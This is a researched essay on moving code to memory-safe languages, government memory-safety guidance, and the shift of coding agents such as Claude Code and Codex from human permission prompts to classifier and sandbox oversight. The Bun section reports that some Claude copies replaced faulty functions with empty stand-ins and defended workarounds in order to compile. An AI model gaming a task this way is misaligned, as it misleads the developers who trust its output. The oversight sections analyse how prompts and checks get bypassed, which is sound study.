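Differential fuzzing misses any mistake in the old program's logic that the translation faithfully copies, because both versions give the same wrong answer. Engineers must also set up the comparison carefully. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in proving software correct, translated a piece of the Linux kernel containing a known flaw. The old code first counted the items it expected, reserved memory for that many, and then sometimes wrote more. The engineers kept the counting step because giving the code a generously sized block of memory, though easier to test, would have prevented the flaw from occurring and made the test worthless.

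The 3,000-line giflib is also very convenient to test, because it takes a file and produces an image. A kernel's behaviour also depends on timing and hardware, so comparing two kernels is much harder. iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that agents are already rewriting Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, in Rust.

### Bun's eleven days

Bun was about 180 times the size of giflib. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. They fuzzed it continuously and ran a memory-error detector on every change, yet the list of fixes for its last Zig version still included many use-after-frees. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises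 his employer's product.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude then listed how long each piece of data had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, they produced 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, writing the 780,000 lines that Bun now contains would take ten hours, but Sumner says none of the code worked at that point.

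Most of the eleven days therefore went on getting the code to compile and pass Bun's tests. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so Sumner could run them on both versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation once all the tests passed on every platform. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

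The tests still missed at least 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one case, a line of Zig checked a result and, as part of the check, added a file to a list the program needed. The Rust translation looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so that version no longer added the file, even though everything worked in the developers' test builds. An agent comparing the two lines could easily conclude that they matched.

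In another regression, Rust prevented an out-of-bounds write. The agents copied an off-by-one mistake from the Zig code and set a size limit too low, which let the mistake take effect. The Rust version stopped with an error, whereas Bun's Zig builds for Linux and macOS had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of the list.

Sumner has since fixed all 19 and reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release and runs 2 to 5 percent faster. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed in July that a copy of Claude Code contained it, though Bun had until then released it only as a preview. This heavy use is better evidence than the test results, but a few months is a short time for a program of this size.

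### Ubuntu's command-line tools

People were replacing C tools with Rust ones before AI reduced the work involved. In October 2025, Ubuntu 25.10 switched to Rust versions of most basic command-line tools, such as those that copy files or show the date. Volunteers had been writing these versions since 2013. Ubuntu 25.10 also switched to a Rust version of sudo, which lets a user run commands as an administrator.

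The new date command ignored the option for showing when a file last changed and gave the current time instead. Ubuntu relied on that option to decide when to look for updates, so some machines stopped checking for them automatically. Comparing the new command with the old one would have revealed the difference, but only if somebody had tried that option.

In November 2025, the developers of the Rust sudo disclosed two security flaws. One could show a partly typed password on the screen if the user waited too long to finish it. The other affected systems set up to ask for the password of the account a command would run as. Sudo recorded the wrong user as having logged in, so someone who knew one account's password could sometimes use other permitted accounts without entering their passwords. Both flaws were mistakes about what the program should do, rather than memory errors, and Rust's compiler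 can't check for such mistakes.

### Why a strict compiler suits agents

Rust's strictness, which puts many people off, helps when an agent writes the code. The compiler's error messages usually identify the faulty line and the rule it breaks, so the agent can change the line, recompile and continue without waiting for a person. Sumner's agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors this way, sorted by file. He calls compiler errors "a better feedback loop than a style guide", because a style guide works only if a reviewer enforces it.

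In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Niko Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's main designers, describes the language's rules as guardrails that keep an agent on track. He argues that tests were never enough to show that a program is correct, and that they are even less adequate for agents, whose code may pass the first few tests and then fail in a way no one imagined. The compiler applies its rules to the whole program, not just to the cases someone thought to test. Matsakis quotes David Tolnay, a colleague in the Rust community, as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust in 2026 so far as in the previous nine years combined. He admits that people would expect him to favour Rust, and that agents have made it easier to try any language.

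Some experimental evidence supports the value of feedback. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 2,653 C programs into Rust and repeatedly repair their failed attempts. The repairs raised the best model's success rate from 54 to 80 percent. That model was GPT-4o, which is now very old, so the rates themselves hardly matter. Some kinds of vulnerability survived translation in the study. It doesn't show that agents do better in Rust than in a more permissive language. Testing that would require giving the same agents the same tasks in both.

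An agent can also get code to compile without doing the job. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies of Claude replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Others left long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The compiler could not have caught the empty functions, because they break none of its rules.

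Even Rust's safety rules have occasional gaps. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is as safe as its designers intend, and that Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program with no unsafe code that read memory it had already freed. The bug had been in the compiler for more than seven years, which suggests that programmers rarely run into it by accident, but an attacker who can submit code to a project might exploit it.

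### Code that nobody has read

At one line a second, a person would need 27 eight-hour days to read Bun's Rust code once. The agents wrote it in less than half that time. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the original, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it makes the project depend on how well a model can detect mistakes made by another copy of itself.

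Independent methods of checking help because they miss different things. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, and only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped. Further experiments put the overlap nearer 60 percent, which still leaves many flaws that only one tool could find. Bun's developers now use both methods. Their fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, which read structured text, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

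Some programmers doubt that translated code is worth having even if it works. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* compares it to "C++ wearing a fake moustache". A line-by-line translation from C++ can keep a design that does not use Rust's ownership rules properly. The result needs more unsafe code and is harder for a Rust programmer to follow. The same article cites the Ladybird browser, whose developers used AI to move one component to Rust, with hundreds of small prompts and frequent stops to clean up.

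Sumner chose a line-by-line translation because his team knew the Zig code well and could find its way around a Rust version with the same structure. About 4 percent of the result is in unsafe blocks, and he plans to reduce that gradually. The approach makes sense because a close copy is easier to compare with the original than a redesign. But much of the benefit of Rust will come only with later changes, and the team must test each of those too. By contrast, no team already knows the code of the rewritten curl, which grew from 185,000 lines of C to 340,000 of Rust.

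Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, thinks the people matter more than the language. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) points out that curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs in the roughly three weeks the agents spent on their translation, and that the Rust version had fixed none of them. By his count, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, only 14 of which a memory-safe language would probably have prevented.

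A reader replied that avoiding 14 vulnerabilities sounded like a good reason to switch. It would be a good reason if the rewrite added fewer than 14 new ones, but Bun's 19 regressions suggest that this is not guaranteed. Stenberg's count also omits severity, which matters because memory errors on Android were far more common among the critical flaws than among the rest.

His objection about maintenance is strongest for a busy project like curl, which accepts about 11 changes a day. A small library that seldom changes is easier to keep up with, and its users may be glad to have any maintainer. But curl has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, which Stenberg credits for making the translation possible. Bun had its test suite, and Google had 30 million GIFs and a working C library to compare against. The 5 or 31 cents a line does not include the cost of building these resources over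 many years. The neglected libraries that Bradley and Sastry most want to rewrite are likely to have fewer tests, so somebody would have to write tests first.

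## What government guidance on memory safety changed

Moving old code out of C costs money even when AI does most of the translating, and customers get much of the benefit. Between 2022 and 2025, US agencies published documents urging companies to switch anyway. All of the guidance was voluntary, and the companies that did most for memory safety had started before any of it appeared.

### From programmers to executives

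The NSA first published its *Software Memory Safety* guide in November 2022. In its announcement, the NSA (2022) advised people who develop and run software to use memory-safe languages "when possible" and to protect other code with compiler options and operating-system settings. Its evidence included the 70 percent figures that Microsoft and Google, two of the industry's largest companies, had already reported.

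In December 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom addressed senior executives instead. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* urges every software manufacturer to publish a plan for eliminating memory errors from its products and to name the senior staff responsible. According to the NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023), the plan should have dated phases and cover training and outside libraries. A router maker might promise to write all new network code in Rust from a certain date, train its programmers before then and replace its riskiest C library a year later.

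Programmers can seldom make such promises, because they don't control the budget or the hiring. CISA and its partners also gave executives a financial reason to adopt safer languages, which would save some of the large sums companies already spend on finding and patching memory errors.

The White House followed in February 2024 with a report, *Back to the Building Blocks*. In its press release, the White House (2024) described the report as written "for engineers by engineers" and asked technology manufacturers to adopt memory-safe languages and researchers to find better ways to measure software security. As Black notes in *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software*, the report also covers safer hardware and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly.

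The White House (2024) also collected endorsements, including one from the head of the satellite company Viasat, but praising a report commits a company to very little.

### Calling the lack of a plan dangerous

CISA and the FBI used the strongest wording in *Product Security Bad Practices* (October 2024), which covers software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and for other functions the country depends on. The agencies wrote that starting a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe language was readily available "is dangerous and significantly elevates risk to national security". They used the same words for any existing product in a memory-unsafe language that had no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026.

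The roadmap had to address the riskiest code first, such as code that faces the network or performs encryption. The company also had to show a reasonable effort to follow the roadmap. Products were exempt if their makers had announced that support would end before 2030, which makes sense because a migration might barely finish before the product was retired.

Manufacturers needed only a roadmap by 2026, so a company could meet the date with all its C code still in place. TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, made the request sound much bigger. The article explains the requirement correctly (Crouse, 2024), but many readers will have seen only the headline.

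CISA and the FBI revised the document in January 2025 after receiving 78 public comments. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) no longer includes a date when it calls the lack of a roadmap dangerous, and it separately recommends that companies publish a roadmap by the end of 2025. Read literally, the new wording is stricter, because a company without a roadmap was now doing something dangerous a year before the deadline. But the agencies may only have been tidying up the text, since they made the same change to their warning about administrator accounts that do not require a second proof of identity by default.

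A new note in the revision acknowledges that migration takes significant time and money. It suggests writing new components in memory-safe languages and protecting the old code with compiler or hardware features. The company could then rewrite the riskiest parts over time. Android had already followed nearly the same sequence.

### Why the word mattered to lawyers

Negligence law can make a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A court deciding what reasonable care required can consider what experts and officials advised at the time. Suppose attackers use a memory error in a pump controller to injure a worker, and the manufacturer had never published a memory-safety plan. The worker's lawyer could show the court a federal document that calls failing to publish one dangerous. That would make it harder for the manufacturer to argue that nobody expected more, though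 it would not settle the case.

The US government had already said it wanted manufacturers to bear more responsibility. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes the national cybersecurity strategy's plan to work with Congress on a law making companies liable for insecure software. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get some protection from lawsuits. *3 Cybersecurity Takeaways From White House Tech Report* (Raul, McInerney and Tirumala, 2024) describes the White House report as part of the same push for accountability. Inside Privacy's *CISA and FBI Publish Product Security Bad Practices* made the same connection when the October guidance appeared. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) called the guide controversial and reported that stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for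 liability rules.

The threat of liability was weaker than it sounds. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that US tort law, including negligence, generally does not make developers pay for economic losses caused by bad code. A factory that lost a week's production to an attack would therefore usually have a much weaker claim than the injured worker. Most attacks on software cost people money or data without injuring anyone.

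Musser also criticises the usual reform proposal, a duty to eliminate security flaws but not other flaws, as technically ambiguous. Heartbleed shows why the two are hard to separate, since the missing length check was an ordinary programming mistake until somebody realised how an attacker could use it.

### What happened at the deadline

When the NSA and CISA published another joint guide in June 2025, they put more emphasis on what was practical. The NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages suited their circumstances and said they need not rewrite all their existing code. The announcement did not mention the roadmap deadline, then six months away. But CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* still called memory-safe languages the most comprehensive protection against memory-safety flaws.

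CISA had also lost the people who led this work. MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* reports that Jack Cable left in January and that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures in April. CISA's acting director told CyberScoop that the agency's methods would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles had not changed.

The 1 January 2026 deadline passed with little visible effect. *Product Security Bad Practices* did not tell companies to send their roadmaps anywhere, and it made no one responsible for checking them. There appears to be no public count of the companies that met the deadline, so it is almost impossible to evaluate. Even a public list of links to the roadmaps would have let customers see which of their suppliers had none.

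Hundreds of companies did sign a separate CISA pledge to build safer products, which Lord and Zabierek had promoted. One of its goals is to reduce whole classes of vulnerability. But CISA and the FBI cite that goal for two kinds of injection flaw, in which a program mistakes a user's input for a command, as well as for memory errors, so signing the pledge does not show that a company has a plan for memory errors.

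Government purchasing could have given the guidance more force, because suppliers that want federal contracts will usually complete the required paperwork. Since 2022, federal policy had required agencies to collect a form in which software suppliers attested that they followed certain secure development practices. The form did not cover the choice of programming language, but officials could have extended it to do so. On 23 January 2026, three weeks after the roadmap deadline, the White House budget office cancelled the requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the government's purchasing rules.

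Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the budget office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The industry group SAFECode partly disagreed. Its director, Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the attestation form "especially burdensome" and had worried mainly that it covered too few practices. Lipner argued that a company with a mature security programme would produce most of the evidence anyway. A small supplier without one might have found the form much harder to complete.

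CISA was still asking for roadmaps in August 2026, in a review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the survival of old kinds of flaw on company culture rather than technical difficulty, and adds that too many vendors have moved too slowly. Lord and Zabierek decided to continue their work outside government and launched their own software safety organisation in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

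### What companies objected to

Companies and programmers objected most often to the cost and difficulty of switching. CPO Magazine lists a lack of third-party libraries and tools among the barriers that remained in 2025. The agencies accepted part of this argument, writing in their June 2025 guide that unsafe languages sometimes "remain practical necessities" (quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*).

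Outside libraries are a problem even for companies that have already switched to memory-safe languages. CISA studied important open-source projects and found that 55 percent of all their code was in memory-unsafe languages. ITPro's *Most open source projects fail to use memory-safe programming languages* reports that the median for the ten largest projects was 62.5 percent. CISA also checked the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages and found components in unsafe languages in all three. A company could write its whole product in Rust and still ship a lot of C to its customers. Its roadmap would then have to cover code that other people maintain, often as volunteers.

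The agencies conceded less to Stroustrup's complaint that they treated C++ as if it were C. The 2025 revision still lists both as examples of unsafe languages. The agencies accept compiler protections for C++, but only as a short-term measure while companies work towards eliminating memory errors.

A company with a small security budget might also argue that it has more urgent problems. CISA's 2026 review found that most break-ins came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for already public flaws. Memory errors were one of several common causes, along with injection flaws and faulty access control. This is a fair reason to install updates and remove default passwords first, which the guidance also recommends, but a weaker reason not to write a roadmap, since the roadmap can schedule memory errors after other work.

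### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union instead passed a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and the devices that contain it. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

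Suppose the router maker discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using an out-of-bounds write in its product. It must send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks after that. The company has to report even if the error is in an open-source library, although it may ask the library's maintainers for help.

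The EU Cyber Resilience Act's rules on product design apply from December 2027. They require a level of security that suits the product's risks, including secure default settings, but they do not require a particular programming language. A company can therefore keep writing C++ if it manages the risk in other ways.

The law may still influence the choice of language indirectly. Every exploited memory error now brings urgent paperwork and official attention, which gives manufacturers slightly more reason to prevent such errors. Authorities should also learn from the reports about exploited flaws that companies might otherwise have kept quiet. If the authorities published totals by type of flaw, outsiders could check how much of the harm memory errors cause without relying on what each company chooses to disclose. The reporting duties are less than three months old, so it is too early to know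 whether either effect will be large.

### Whether guidance led or followed

Several of the most important changes in the move to memory-safe software came before the November 2022 guidance, which suggests that the guidance did not start the move.

| Year | Companies and open-source projects | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft publishes its 70 percent figure; Android starts moving new code to safe languages | |
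| 2021 | Android 12 lets developers use Rust | |
| 2022 | Most new code in Android 13 is memory-safe; Chrome turns on bounds checks in its C++ library; Torvalds merges Rust support into Linux | NSA guide (November) |
| 2023 | Apple measures the cost of its bounds checks for C | Guide to roadmaps (December) |
| 2024 | Google reports bounds checks on by default across its servers | White House report (February); *Bad Practices* (October) |
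| 2025 | Apple releases iPhones with memory tagging; Linux ends its Rust experiment | *Bad Practices* revised (January); NSA and CISA guide (June) |

Most of the fall in Android's memory errors had also happened by the end of 2022, so a document published that November can't have caused it. Some later changes came from work that began before the guidance, since Arm's memory tagging and the effort to bring Rust into Linux both date from 2019. Officials may have encouraged companies privately before publishing anything, but the companies had strong reasons of their own, because they had counted their vulnerabilities and were paying to fix them.

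People who wanted to keep C++, including Stroustrup, did react to the guidance. Official pressure may also have made the work on C++26's hardened library seem more urgent, but Google's experience with such a library was reason enough.

The guidance more plausibly helped engineers who already wanted to change. The maker of an industrial controller probably has too few recorded vulnerabilities for its own count to be convincing, and its managers may assume that Google's problems have little to do with theirs. An engineer there could now show them a document from the security agencies of five countries, addressed to executives and describing a sequence of steps that had already worked on Android. The Internet Society evidently thought managers needed persuading, since it published advice on how to talk to them about memory safety.

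There is little direct evidence, however, that managers changed their budgets. In February 2025, 21 specialists from universities and industry published an article calling for common standards for memory safety. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, written by one of them for Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes slow adoption to real costs, disruption and unclear market demand. These specialists would probably have noticed if many customers had been asking their suppliers for roadmaps by then. Customers also need an agreed definition of memory safety before they can require it in a contract.

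This evidence is weakest for the companies that the guidance was most likely to help. Google and Apple publish detailed accounts of their security work, while a maker of pump controllers may switch programming languages without announcing it. To measure the effect, someone would need to check whether suppliers of critical infrastructure started using memory-safe languages after October 2024 more often than similar companies outside the guidance's main audience. A public list of roadmaps would have been a good starting point.

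## How coding agents came to run without human approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier rather than a person approves the agent's actions. Anthropic took less than five months to turn this mode from an experiment into the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, while CISA and the FBI gave companies more than a year to write a memory-safety roadmap. By the time auto mode became the default, many developers had switched off their permission prompts or stopped reading them. A trial by Anthropic suggests that people who did answer the prompts caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

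### From asking every time to a new default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, reports that Claude Code is read-only by default and requires approval for each edit or command. An agent that edited two files and ran the tests three times could therefore stop five times for approval.

Users who disliked the interruptions could start Claude Code with a flag named "dangerously skip permissions", which turns on bypass mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users see a warning the first time and must accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. Once they accept, the warning normally doesn't appear again. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. Claude Code still asks before a few drastic deletions in this mode, but in a recent version, a setting with "even more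 dangerously" in its name lets users turn off that prompt too.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview. Anthropic described manual mode as safe but acknowledged that users could not start a large task in it and walk away. At this stage, the company presented auto mode as a replacement for bypass mode. Its engineers wrote that the new mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

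In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) made the bolder claim that the classifier was safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Enterprise and cloud customers at first had to opt in, but by late September Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described a version in which auto mode was the default. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in a correction dated 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

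Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those that scripts run unattended and those at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In unattended sessions, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged the approval in advance. People who had already chosen another default kept it, even if it was bypass mode, though subscribers might see one prompt asking whether to switch.

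The software developer Jeroen Vonk had been using auto mode by choice since at least June. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026), he wrote that making it the default in August was different, because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Hoare's customers, by contrast, were asked whether they wanted their checks switched off.

### Defaults at OpenAI and GitHub

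OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relied more heavily on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the modes users could choose in April 2026. In the default mode, Codex could read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands inside the sandbox. It needed a person's approval for anything else, such as most network access. Full Access mode removed both the restrictions and the approval prompts.

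OpenAI then added Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user. The company illustrated this with 10,000 actions from its own use, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user had to answer three prompts instead of 720.

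So OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar arrangements, but a Codex user has more protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The sandbox applies the same limits whatever the reviewing agent concludes. Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that users control those limits, so the protection also depends on how tightly they set them. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

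The companies also give their automated reviewers different information. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares Claude Code, Codex and another agent, Qwen Code. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not see the results of the agent's tool calls. The reviewer in Codex sees a shortened version of them and can look things up itself. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, the results might show which job belongs to the user.

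*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub's Copilot coding agent can save changes to a separate branch of a project but can't push them directly to the main one. This protects the main version of the code without requiring anyone to approve each step. It wouldn't undo a step that affected something outside the project, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

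Salerno and colleagues also cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could not see into or control very well. The defaults of 2026 mostly moved people from manual approval to automated decisions.

### How people answered the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent it published in March. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

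This contrast is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Users who reject a plan may only want a different design, and Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan prompts them to say what should change. They seldom have a reason to refuse a request to run the tests. If nearly all requests are harmless, an attentive person will approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99 percent of the requests it received, which doesn't show that it had stopped reading them.

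By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes developers who once exempted a harmless command as well as those who never see a prompt. A clearer sign of agents running without approval is that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some presumably ran inside containers, as Anthropic recommends.

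People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval about 20 percent of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns rather than 5. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of approving each step. This works when a coding task goes in the wrong direction, because a developer can stop and redo it, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes something in under a second.

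Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their good habits, so the true proportion of careful readers is probably lower.

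*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Even among developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61 percent. Reviewing code doesn't reveal everything an agent did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

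Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both whether they hear of problems and how many actions they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported checking six of the seven types of action less closely than other developers did.

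These results are surprising, but the researchers had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished too quickly and five because the respondent admitted to being a bot. Developers who know more about security may also report their own habits more honestly. Still, the survey does not support the hope that people will read prompts once they understand the danger.

### Why developers stopped reading

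Developers often call bypass mode "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". The name may partly reflect bravado, which would fit the old belief that a good enough programmer doesn't need protection from mistakes. A flag with "dangerously" in its name may also appeal to people who pride themselves on knowing what they are doing.

When developers explain why they let agents run without approval, though, they mostly talk about time. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that constant prompts defeat the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another found it exhausting to read each request. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four agents at once and doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". Vorwerck (2026) quotes him in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published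 by Anthropic.

Most people in the survey also had limits, so they weren't simply boasting about taking risks. About 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never let it act as the system's administrator. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive, preferred to carry out any necessary deletions personally. People don't always keep to such limits, however, by the time they reach the fiftieth prompt.

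Coding agents came to run without human approval partly because of the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the user can't judge it without opening the script. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't be used to estimate how often people approve everything automatically without trouble.

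*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts would help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that names only the file and the recipient gives the user no reason to refuse.

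The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and asked each person to judge six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
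| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt cut harmful approvals by more than half, and most of the gain came from giving people more information. Organising the information better probably helped too, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

But people took about twice as long to answer the better prompts. Answering 100 prompts a day would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the best version. Developers who already resent the prompts would hardly welcome the extra time. The volunteers also knew their only task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were harmful. A developer who sees one harmful request in thousands would find it much harder to stay alert.

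A less forgiving description of this pattern is "normalisation of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals because earlier flights had returned safely. NASA kept accepting the damage until the *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. A developer who has skipped a thousand prompts without harm may likewise conclude that skipping them is safe. The steady rise in automatic approval with experience fits this description, and so does the survey finding that developers who were more aware of problems were not more careful. The increase in interruptions fits it less well, since people who had stopped worrying would have less reason to watch.

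Developers turned off approval prompts mostly for convenience, which was fairly reasonable given how the prompts were designed. If prompts offer little protection, a developer loses little by turning them off. The mistake is to put nothing in their place. Sandboxes were available, but keeping them configured also took time.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show whether people notice dangerous commands, so Anthropic ran a controlled trial. It paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

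Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
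| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had required both the classifier and a person to approve every command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but requires them to answer every prompt in every session.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier had missed, or 5 percent. If they had done as well on these as on the commands overall, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, even though people know things about their work that a classifier doesn't.

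The trial also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, they approved roughly five out of six. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but not nearly enough to match the classifier.

The trial's main weakness is that the testers had no stake in the code. They would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed the test environment, whereas a developer could lose a week's work. Developers also know their own projects and might notice a command that doesn't belong. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real developers probably catch more than 13.6 percent of such commands, but they would need to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

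Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the trial can't show whether people become more careful after a scare, or whether some are consistently good at spotting danger. If some are, a company could give them the riskiest work.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, though they spent only about eight seconds on each action.

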